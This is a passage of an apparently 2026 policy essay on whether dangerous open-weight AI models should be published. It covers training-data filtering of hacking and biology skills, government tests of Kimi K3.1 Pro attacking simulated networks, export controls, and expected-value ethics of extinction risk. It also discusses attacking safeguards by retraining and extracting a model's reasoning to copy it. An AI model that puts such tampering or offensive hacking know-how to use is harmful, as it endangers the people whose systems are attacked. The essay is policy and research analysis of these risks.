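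The most likely explanation is that much of the skill in hacking comes from general ability. Exploiting a flaw requires understanding a large program, working out how it behaves in unusual conditions and writing code that works. A model practises all of this when it learns to program, so removing training material labelled "security" leaves most of the skill intact.

Moonshot's comparison doesn't prove this, however. The filter may have missed some relevant material. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, so filtering the new training data could not remove what K3 had already learned. A model trained only on filtered data from the start might be weaker.

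Kimi K3 did well on general tests, but CAISI found it well behind the best American models at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. An American official had accused Moonshot of copying Claude this way. If the explanation is right, Claude's safeguards accidentally filtered K3's training data and limited its hacking ability for a while. This remains speculation, and more training in other subjects was followed by a large rise in hacking ability anyway.

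Moonshot's stated goal was the modest one of keeping open models from pushing the limits of hacking. It thought access to such skills should spread gradually so that defenders could benefit too. On Moonshot's own test, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above DeepSeek's open model before the cuts and below it afterwards. This is a reasonable way to limit marginal risk, but it leaves a very capable hacking tool in public hands.

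On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, the closed model Anthropic released in June, in independent tests on three new simulated networks. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version that Mythos 5 never finished, but neither got through the hardest network.

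These are small numbers, and nobody was defending the networks. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The cuts did not stop Kimi from matching a closed model whose hacking skills the US government had considered dangerous enough to restrict.

### Why biology may suit filtering better

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in only a small part of it, but fails for broad tendencies. A model can learn the result of a particular experiment only from the few documents that report it, whereas it can pick up rudeness from almost any part of the data. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

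Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon seems to come from experiments, and clever reasoning can't reliably replace their results. The AI agents in ABC-Bench, for example, did worse when a task required new reasoning than when they could rely on published knowledge. Removing a few specialised papers from the training data also takes away nothing that most users need.

Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Material that teaches a model to repair security flaws also teaches it to recognise them, so filtering the training data strictly enough to remove hacking skill would probably make the model worse at programming and at defending systems. A model can also learn hacking by practice, because it can run an attack on a test system and find out within seconds whether it worked. Biologists need a laboratory and may wait days for a result.

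The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities. A more precise filter might help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual words or pieces of words from the training data instead of whole documents. They acknowledge that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter correctly, but still consider filtering safer than relying on today's alternatives.

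The fields differ only in degree. On one measure, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss in the largest protein model, and the filter made almost no difference for some other viruses. Training on permitted data also recovered between a third and nearly two-thirds of the lost ability to predict mutations in viral proteins, depending on the test. So general knowledge can fill some gaps in biology too, and better models may fill more.

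Filtering out information about viruses also makes a model less useful to biologists developing vaccines. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that might reduce this problem by concentrating sensitive knowledge in a small group of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and offer the complete model to trusted researchers.

### What a developer would have to show

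A developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill needs a comparison like Moonshot's, with a version of the same model trained on unfiltered data. Without it, a low score might only mean that the model is weak in general. For the largest models, training the second version would nearly double the cost, and it would create the model the developer wants to avoid, which someone might steal. A cheaper option is to make the same comparison with smaller models of several sizes and estimate the effect at full size, though the trend may not continue.

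The tests also have to measure the skill properly. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone could score 46 percent on a standard biology test with four options per question just by choosing the longest answer. They dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone. Even a better test would cover only knowledge, which is just part of what an attacker needs.

The developer has to attack its own safeguard as a capable opponent would, by retraining the model, giving it relevant documents, and doing both together. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists testing under realistic tampering among the field's unsolved problems. A safeguard that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Developers could therefore pay outside teams to attack the safeguard before release, and judge its strength by the successful attack that needed the fewest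 resources.

Maiwald and colleagues count a skill as restored when the filtered model matches its unfiltered counterpart, and they report the cost of restoring it in dollars. This is more useful to a regulator than the number of training steps. The figure should also include the cost of data and expertise, and it should leave a margin for falling costs, because computing gets cheaper while the published weights stay available.

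AISI published its results more than a month after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was too late to affect the decision to release them, though the results could still inform defenders.

Someone other than the developer should also know what the filter removed. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety techniques can help censors, points out that they can also erase historical events or political views, and that a filtered public dataset can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Publishing the full list of removed documents might show attackers where to look, so O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private. An independent body could instead inspect the list and confirm that it includes documents about weapons but none about politics.

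## Whether restrictions would keep dangerous models out of reach

No published safeguard has yet withstood a well-funded attacker, so keeping the weights private remains the surest way to stop people from modifying a dangerous model. The third premise of the survival argument is that keeping them private lowers the risk. The usual objection is that if one company or country withholds a model, another will soon publish one that is just as dangerous, so the careful developer loses customers and influence without reducing the danger.

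This objection is stronger against a company that acts alone than against a rule that binds everyone able to build such a model, because only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, can train one from scratch. Thousands of other organisations can only adapt a strong open-weight model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) mentions that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model in June 2026, but the city had built it on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national model also builds on Qwen.

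How much influence a developer loses depends on what it withholds. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and is still among the most influential AI companies, because it sells access to them. A developer that also refused to sell access would lose much more influence.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the directive applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic objected that the weakness in Fable's safeguards was narrow, and that people could get similar help from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

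Zhipu gave paying subscribers its new model, GLM-5.2, the next day and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Its announcement, quoted in GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026), referred to leading models that "suddenly become unavailable". The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the US government lifted the controls on 30 June. Access began to return the next day. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future leading models before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

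Zhipu can't have built GLM-5.2 in response to the suspension, because training a model with 753 billion weights takes much longer than four days. It had already published two predecessors of similar size, so it would probably have released this one anyway, but the suspension gave it a good moment and a selling point. GLM-5.2 also wasn't equal to Fable. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from February, so nobody could get Fable's full abilities by downloading it.

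Later events support the objection better. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Attackers could therefore have downloaded a model of similar hacking ability less than five months after the suspension began, even if the US government had kept it in force.

The episode is weaker evidence about withholding weights, because Anthropic had never published them. Customers looked for alternatives because they had suddenly lost a service they relied on. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls, and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew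 from under 2 percent of use in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. They wrote on 1 July, so the suspension can explain very little of that growth. Lower prices are a more likely cause.

### What governments can still control

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The table compares what the main points of control can do before and after a dangerous model is released.

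| Point of control | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules on weights | Stop a company from publishing | Little, since copies are already abroad |
| Chips | Slow the training of the model | Limit how many copies someone can run |
| Cloud computing | Deny a developer rented chips | Let cloud companies turn away suspicious customers |
| Hosting sites | Refuse models that nobody has tested | Remove the copies that are easiest to find |
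| Developer liability | Give the company a reason to be careful | Compensate victims, as far as the company can pay |
| Limits on distillation | Slow rivals who copy closed models | Nothing, since anyone can copy the open model |

A ban on exporting model weights would in practice ban publishing them, because a publisher can't check who downloads them the way a machinery exporter can check who is buying. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse at home.

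Chips are easier to control because few companies can make them and customs officers can inspect them. Evidence suggests that American restrictions have limited Chinese companies' computing power, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), but DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models. Developers can get more out of scarce chips with more efficient methods, or buy other chips. Zhipu purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

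Chip controls may even encourage open release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve their users while training the next model. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by letting them run the model themselves.

Companies can also rent chips in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

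Cloud companies can still help restrict a model after it is public, because most people who want to run one of the largest open-weight models privately have to rent the chips, and the cloud company can ask who they are. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers abandon export controls that fail and look more to companies that provide access to models. But a cloud company may not see what a customer does with a private copy, and people can run smaller models without the cloud. Hosting sites can delete a model's files, but a site in another country can still offer them.

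Liability law could make developers more careful by making them pay for damage. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive holds software developers strictly liable, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States has no federal liability law for AI.

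Liability works better for limited harms than for catastrophes. Greenblatt's figures imply a value of $1 million to $10 million per life. At the low end, a pandemic that killed 30 million people would cost $30 trillion. Anthropic's entire value in May was about 3 percent of that. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. The victims would also have to show which model the attackers had used.

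Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which lets a developer copy some of the other model's abilities without repeating all the work. In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the company's countermeasures, including one that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. If these measures slow rivals, they give defenders more time without restricting what anyone may publish. But a rival can pose as many ordinary customers, and once one open-weight model has a dangerous skill, other developers can distil that skill from it unobserved.

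### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Kahn cites the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who says US efforts to restrict the spread of software have generally failed and gives the example of encryption. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether he had broken the law, then dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile supporters had printed PGP's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

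The controls also did lasting damage. American companies had made weaker versions of their software for foreign customers, and many websites still accepted the weak encryption long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit this to break into supposedly secure connections.

The comparison with the encryption program PGP works well for published weights, which people can copy just as easily, but it fails for training. One programmer could write PGP on an ordinary computer using published mathematics, so no government could prevent foreigners from writing something equivalent. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. A government therefore has a much better chance of delaying a new model than it had of delaying a new encryption program.

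The consequences of failure also differ. Encryption mainly protects its users, so the failure of the controls made many of them safer, though it also made some police work harder. The public would get no comparable protection if a rule failed to contain a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act does not ban open-weight models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, but exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

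The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others because of their abilities. Developers of all these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer to withdraw a model and fine the developer for refusing, but withdrawal does not delete copies already downloaded. A foreign company with no business in Europe may also have little reason to pay a fine.

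American policy has moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempting published weights. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and in July adopted a plan that encouraged open models.

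In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine some new models for up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees. Officials presented the testing framework to companies on 4 August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report based on American press coverage, the framework applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt for now, though the government might include them later if there is a breakthrough in open-weight models.

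If the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, testing has to come before publication, because that is the last chance to keep an open-weight model from attackers. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that developers should have to reduce the risks of their models whether or not they publish the weights. If Congress ever required a licence to publish, the dispute over whether weights are speech would matter. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any such system, however the courts settle that question.

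The US government has also looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that officials had considered trade blacklists, limits on government purchasing and security warnings. By November they were discussing whether to require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen, would have to post such a notice. The requirement might reduce American companies' reliance on Chinese technology, but criminals would not comply with it.

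### China's support for both openness and control

Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should encourage "open source and openness". He then said AI needed to be kept secure and controllable, and ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and security but has not decided how to balance them, and warns against reading Xi's support for openness as a promise to allow open release whatever the danger.

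The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. It did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so Webster infers that it considered their risks acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, because people in China have to identify themselves to get online and the authorities monitor the main platforms closely. A growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems more likely to do so. Webster wrote this before Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, which the government also allowed.

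On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. It would not cover technology already public through open-source release. The draft also offers automatic licences for open-source releases, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 22 October an account affiliated with state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

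China's draft does not cover foreign access through apps and APIs, which the American directive of June restricted. If the draft becomes law, it may not stop any open release at first, but a registration system would give the government an established step at which it could refuse one. Chinese companies already need a security assessment before offering AI services to the public in China, and more than 700 models had gone through the filing process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

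### What a delay of months is worth

Withholding a model can help even if every restriction eventually fails, as long as people use the delay to prepare. Just Security doubts that export controls can determine which country leads in AI, but accepts that they "may buy time". How much that time helps depends on how long it takes to prepare defences.

Suppose a closed model reveals a new danger and defenders start work immediately. If they need six months, perhaps to repair software, delaying the release of an equivalent open-weight model by four months removes two-thirds of the time attackers would have it before defenders are ready. If they need three years, perhaps to develop protection against a new disease, the same delay removes only a ninth.

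Withholding a model is worth more if there is some chance that nobody else will publish an equivalent one. Suppose the defence takes three years, and there is a 90 percent chance that a rival publishes after four months and a 10 percent chance that nobody does before the defence is ready. On average, withholding removes 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 = 7.2 months of exposure, or 20 percent of the 36 months. Half of that reduction comes from the unlikely case that nobody else publishes. If the chance of that case were 20 percent, the total reduction would be 29 percent.

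A developer that expects other models to substitute for its own can still have a good reason to withhold it, provided that defenders use the delay. The example assumes that the monthly risk stays constant and ignores what patients, scientists and businesses lose by waiting. A developer would have to weigh those losses against the reduction in risk.

Withholding new models also does nothing about abilities that are already public. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man in Addis Ababa with little apparent skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren thinks that by June 2026 the same man could easily have automated his attacks with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer.

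### What the United States and China would have to agree

Restrictions would last longer if China and the United States both stopped their companies from publishing dangerous models. Such an agreement would be unusually easy to monitor, because publishing a model, unlike training one, can't be done in secret. But each country would discover a violation by the other only after the weights were public, so the agreement would also need checks before release. China's registration system and America's testing framework could provide these checks, but neither is currently designed to block open-weight models.

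The two governments would first have to define which abilities are too dangerous. Biology is the most promising subject, as Amodei suggested, because both countries are at risk. Hacking would be harder to agree on because the two governments hack each other. Each side would also have to trust the other's test results without seeing the weights or revealing its own knowledge of weapons. They might agree on shared, harmless substitute tests, or let specialists from both countries observe the testing.

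Theft would be another problem. If a restricted model appeared online, its developer could blame hackers, and the other government might be unable to tell whether that was true. Both countries would need minimum standards for protecting weights. They would also need to involve the few developers elsewhere that can train strong models, because a single release from a third country would undo the agreement, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

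China would presumably want something in return for restricting open models. Webster writes that openness brings Chinese companies benefits including attention, investment and possibly more foreign customers for Chinese cloud services. Open models also undercut the prices of American companies, so an American proposal to restrict them could look like an attempt to protect those companies. The United States could offer to sell China more advanced chips, which would help Chinese companies serve customers directly instead of giving their models away. But the same chips would help them train stronger models, and China may not value the offer much. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after the United States approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying them in order to build demand for Chinese chips.

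## Whether the risk of extinction overrides freedom

Even if the United States and China agreed on restrictions that worked, people would still lose the use of some models. The survival argument therefore needs its fourth premise, that no gain in freedom or revenue makes up for the loss of humanity. As worded, the premise covers only the certain loss of humanity, not a small added chance of it.

People could weigh survival against freedom in three ways. Survival might have absolute priority, so that even the smallest risk to it outweighs any amount of freedom. It might take priority only when the risk is above some threshold. Or it might be one very large value among others, weighted by the probability of losing it.

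### Absolute priority

Philosophers say that one value has lexical priority over another if no quantity of the lesser value can outweigh it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows what such a ranking implies when people are unsure what their actions will lead to. Almost any action has some chance, however small, of causing almost any result, so someone who must never risk a certain outcome can do almost nothing.

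An absolute rule against risking extinction would forbid both publishing a model and keeping it private. Thieves might steal the weights of a private model, and the model might have helped someone stop an epidemic if it had been published. The rule would also forbid teaching virology, because a course might train a future attacker.

A defender of absolute priority could reply that people should choose whichever option has the lowest risk of extinction. Freedom would then matter only when two options carried exactly the same risk. Governments would have to ground all passenger planes permanently if doing so slowed the spread of disease enough to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Few people who put survival first would accept that.

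Huemer also considers applying the priority only when the bad outcome is certain. That avoids the absurd demands but makes the rule useless in practice, since nobody is ever certain that releasing a model will end humanity.

### A threshold for risk

A threshold avoids both extremes. Suppose developers may not publish a model if doing so carries more than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, however great the benefits. Below that limit, they weigh risks and benefits in the ordinary way.

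Huemer objects that two actions can each fall below the limit on risk but exceed it together. Small marginal risks add up over many releases, so two releases could each be permissible alone while publishing both would be forbidden. He makes the same point about criminal trials. A court that convicts whenever it is almost sure of guilt will eventually punish someone innocent. If knowingly punishing the innocent is always wrong, each conviction may be acceptable even though the court system as a whole is not.

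A limit on total risk would solve this, but someone would have to divide the allowance among developers, or the first to publish could use it all. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) takes a more optimistic view of the theory, arguing that people can keep strict priorities and still get satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

Any limit would still be partly arbitrary. A release that added 0.99 in a million to the risk of extinction could go ahead for modest benefits, whereas one that added 1.01 in a million could not, even if it would save 100,000 lives. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but they still make drivers safer. A threshold therefore seems more convincing as a rule for regulators than as a basic truth about what matters.

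### The expected-value argument

The third approach is to multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. There are about 8.2 billion people, so a one-in-a-million added chance of extinction amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. Like Greenblatt's estimate, this is an average over possible outcomes. Someone who takes this approach considers the risk as bad as the certain deaths of 8,200 people.

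Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom considers a future in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. If each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out people who might live on other planets.

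Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He called this rule "maxipok". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the rule is wrong even for people who care greatly about the distant future, because many other projects have comparable expected value.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks calculations like Bostrom's greatly exaggerate the stakes. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that people who survive one danger still face all the others. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many of the researchers who worry most about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

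Bostrom's calculation also assumes a steady population, but birth rates are falling. Thorstad cites Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that at most about 30 billion more people will be born if current trends continue. The table applies these assumptions to a one-in-a-million added chance of extinction and leaves out the 8,200 expected deaths among people already alive.

| Assumption about the future | Expected future lives | Expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk |
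|---|---|---|
| A billion people for a billion years, with no later catastrophe | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion lives |
| The same population, with a 1% risk of extinction per century | 100 billion | 100,000 lives |
| The same population, with a 20% risk per century | 4 billion | 4,000 lives |
| Birth rates stay low, with no later catastrophe | 30 billion | 30,000 lives |

Surprisingly, pessimism about the future weakens the expected-value argument. According to a short version of Thorstad's model on the blog Practical Ethics, if each century is worth *v* and has a risk *r* of extinction, preventing extinction now is worth at most *v*/*r*. If the risk is 20 percent, that is five times the value of one century.

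However, the model assumes that the risk stays constant. If humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, the future could still be very long. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will survive for a billion years, or that it won't. Even a 10 percent chance of Bostrom's long future would make a one-in-a-million risk equivalent to losing a billion future lives. So Thorstad's corrections show that the stakes might be modest, but they don't rule out enormous ones.

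People also disagree about whether it is bad for future generations never to exist. Those who think it isn't can ignore the table and count only the 8,200 deaths, which would still be a serious loss.

### Why enormous stakes do not settle the matter

Suppose publishing a model raises the probability of permanent disaster through misuse by *a*. It may also lower the probability of permanent disaster from other causes by *b*, for example by making it harder for a tyrant to monopolise AI. Let *V* be the value that a permanent disaster would destroy, and let *B* be the ordinary benefits of publication, such as better medicine and greater freedom, minus ordinary harms, such as fraud or a pandemic that humanity survives.

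Publication changes the total chance of permanent disaster by *a* − *b*, so it adds an expected loss of (*a* − *b*)*V*. It does more good than harm if

*B* > (*a* − *b*)*V*.

If *V* is the 8.2 billion people alive today, *a* is three in a million and *b* is one in a million, the right-hand side is 16,400 lives, and the benefits must be worth more than that. If the two probabilities are swapped, the right-hand side is minus 16,400, and publication would be better even if its ordinary harms exceeded its benefits by up to 16,400 lives. Greenblatt's argument for accepting many deaths works like this, with the risk of an AI takeover as the main part of *b*.

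If *V* is Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the same difference of two in a million is worth 20 billion lives. Ordinary benefits could hardly ever match that, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether *a* is larger than *b*. Lessig and Bengio expect misuse to be the greater danger once models are capable enough, while Howard fears the concentration of power more. They could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed completely about the value of humanity's future.

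Larger stakes also require more precise estimates. Suppose the ordinary benefits are worth 100,000 lives. If only living people count, publication is worthwhile as long as *a* exceeds *b* by less than about 12 in a million. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the difference must be less than one in 100 billion. No test of a model could measure a difference that small, let alone the effect of the model's release on the chance of tyranny.

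The inequality treats all permanent disasters as equally bad, which they may not be. People living under a permanent dictatorship might still have lives worth living. If the dictatorship destroyed only half as much value as extinction, *b* would count for half as much. A release that raised the risk of extinction by two in a million and lowered the risk of dictatorship by three in a million would then do more harm than good.

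Uncertainty about *a* and *b* can be a reason to wait. Suppose *a* − *b* is equally likely to be plus or minus two in a million, and a developer could find out which within a year. Publishing immediately would leave the expected risk unchanged. Waiting and then publishing only if the answer was favourable would save an average of 8,200 people alive today, minus the benefits lost during the year. This argument holds only if the developer learns something and the danger of tyranny doesn't grow much in the meantime. It doesn't support an indefinite delay with no research planned.

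### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Critics object that if the stakes are large enough, expected value can justify almost any sacrifice for an almost negligible chance of success. Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades "fanaticism". Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate it with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. This seems a good deal, so the person accepts. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of working.

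Every trade looked sensible, but together they were disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for evaluating such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and favours giving up any certain benefit for a minute chance of a sufficiently large one.
- It is timid, and sometimes permits refusing an enormous gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability.
- It allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

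Rejecting fanaticism also creates problems, and philosophers disagree about which problems to accept. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism causes worse problems than accepting it. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett) replies that the more plausible moderate views escape some of these problems and that fanatics face the rest too. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) takes a position in between, that a rational person may have a range of attitudes to extreme risks but not the most extreme attitude in either direction.

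This dispute matters less for open-weight models than it may seem, because it depends on how small the probability of extinction is. An American has roughly a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 200-mile drive, and people wear seat belts on much shorter trips. Someone can reject the devil's last ticket and still think a one-in-a-million risk to everyone alive deserves attention. If the risk is one in 10²⁰, the objection applies in full.

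A tiny chance of catastrophe can be used to argue for either publishing or withholding a model. An opponent of open release could point to a minute chance that publishing the model leads to extinction, and a supporter could point to a minute chance that withholding it leads to a permanent dictatorship. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one very small probability from another, so people sometimes have good reason to treat such probabilities as zero. If both chances are that small, the decision should depend on the ordinary benefits and harms.

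### Unreliable estimates

There are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate its probability. Thorstad criticises in particular an influential estimate in *The Precipice*, where the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at one in 30.

*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Ord's evidence, which includes laboratory accidents, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the spread of cheap biotechnology. Thorstad accepts much of it but thinks it shows only that serious outbreaks are possible. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists, yet one expert Thorstad quotes doubts that it produced a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle. In 2014 the US government commissioned a thousand-page report on risky virus research, and none of the outbreaks it modelled killed more than 80 million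 people. Thorstad also rejects Ord's claim that Aum Shinrikyo was trying to destroy humanity.

A commenter replied that the estimate runs to 2100, and biotechnology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than today's. No direct evidence about 2085 could exist yet. The reply is fair and explains why the evidence is thin, but it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of one in 30 over one in 3,000.

Published estimates of the risk of an existential biological catastrophe vary widely. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* discusses three methods that the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used to estimate it, with results ranging from 1.6 in a million to 2 in 100 per century. If publishing a model raised this risk by a thousandth of its current level, the release would cause 164,000 expected deaths among people now alive under the highest estimate and about 13 under the lowest.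 A regulator could therefore justify either allowing or prohibiting the release by choosing which estimate to use.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not base decisions on these estimates, because they make speculation look like measurement. But ignoring the estimates doesn't make the risk zero. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, considers extinction unlikely but says nobody can rule it out. Estimates of how much open models protect against tyranny are at least as speculative, and supporters of openness rarely give any.

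A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by considering smaller catastrophes first. If a release would probably cause more deaths through ordinary epidemics than it would prevent, *B* is negative. The developer then has a good reason to withhold the model without estimating the chance of extinction, unless the release would significantly reduce some other existential risk.

### Rights on both sides

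People who regard freedom as a right may object to the whole calculation. A right protects people even when violating it would produce somewhat more good overall. For example, a government must not jail an innocent person to calm an angry crowd, even if the crowd would otherwise injure several people.

Many defenders of rights make an exception for disasters. On threshold views, a right holds until enough is at stake, so the government might be allowed to jail an innocent person if that were the only way to save a city. Robert Nozick defended unusually strict rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but even he left open whether people may violate them to avert a catastrophe.

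These views are harder to apply when extinction is only a risk. Suppose a threat to a million lives overrides rights. Extinction would kill 8,200 times as many people, but a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to only 8,200 expected deaths. If only the size of the possible disaster counts, even the slightest risk of extinction overrides rights, and survival again has absolute priority. If expected deaths count, the chance of extinction must reach about 1.2 in 10,000 before it overrides rights. Counting expected deaths is much more plausible, but it means that smaller risks of extinction don't justify restricting publication.

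The people who might die also have rights. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to certain risks of serious harm, but that an ethics of risk must also respect the rights of those who impose risks. If imposing any risk on others were forbidden, nobody could drive a car. Publishing a model exposes billions of people to its risks without their consent, and most of them can't avoid those risks by declining to use it. Withholding the model may leave them more exposed to others' power, also without their consent.

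The objection from rights is much stronger against a government ban than against a developer's decision to withhold a model. Nobody has an obvious right to a company's unpublished weights, and the free software movement accepts that people may keep a program for private use. The survival argument's conclusion is only that developers should not publish dangerous models. Someone could agree with that and still oppose giving governments the power to ban their publication.

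### Freedom and survivors

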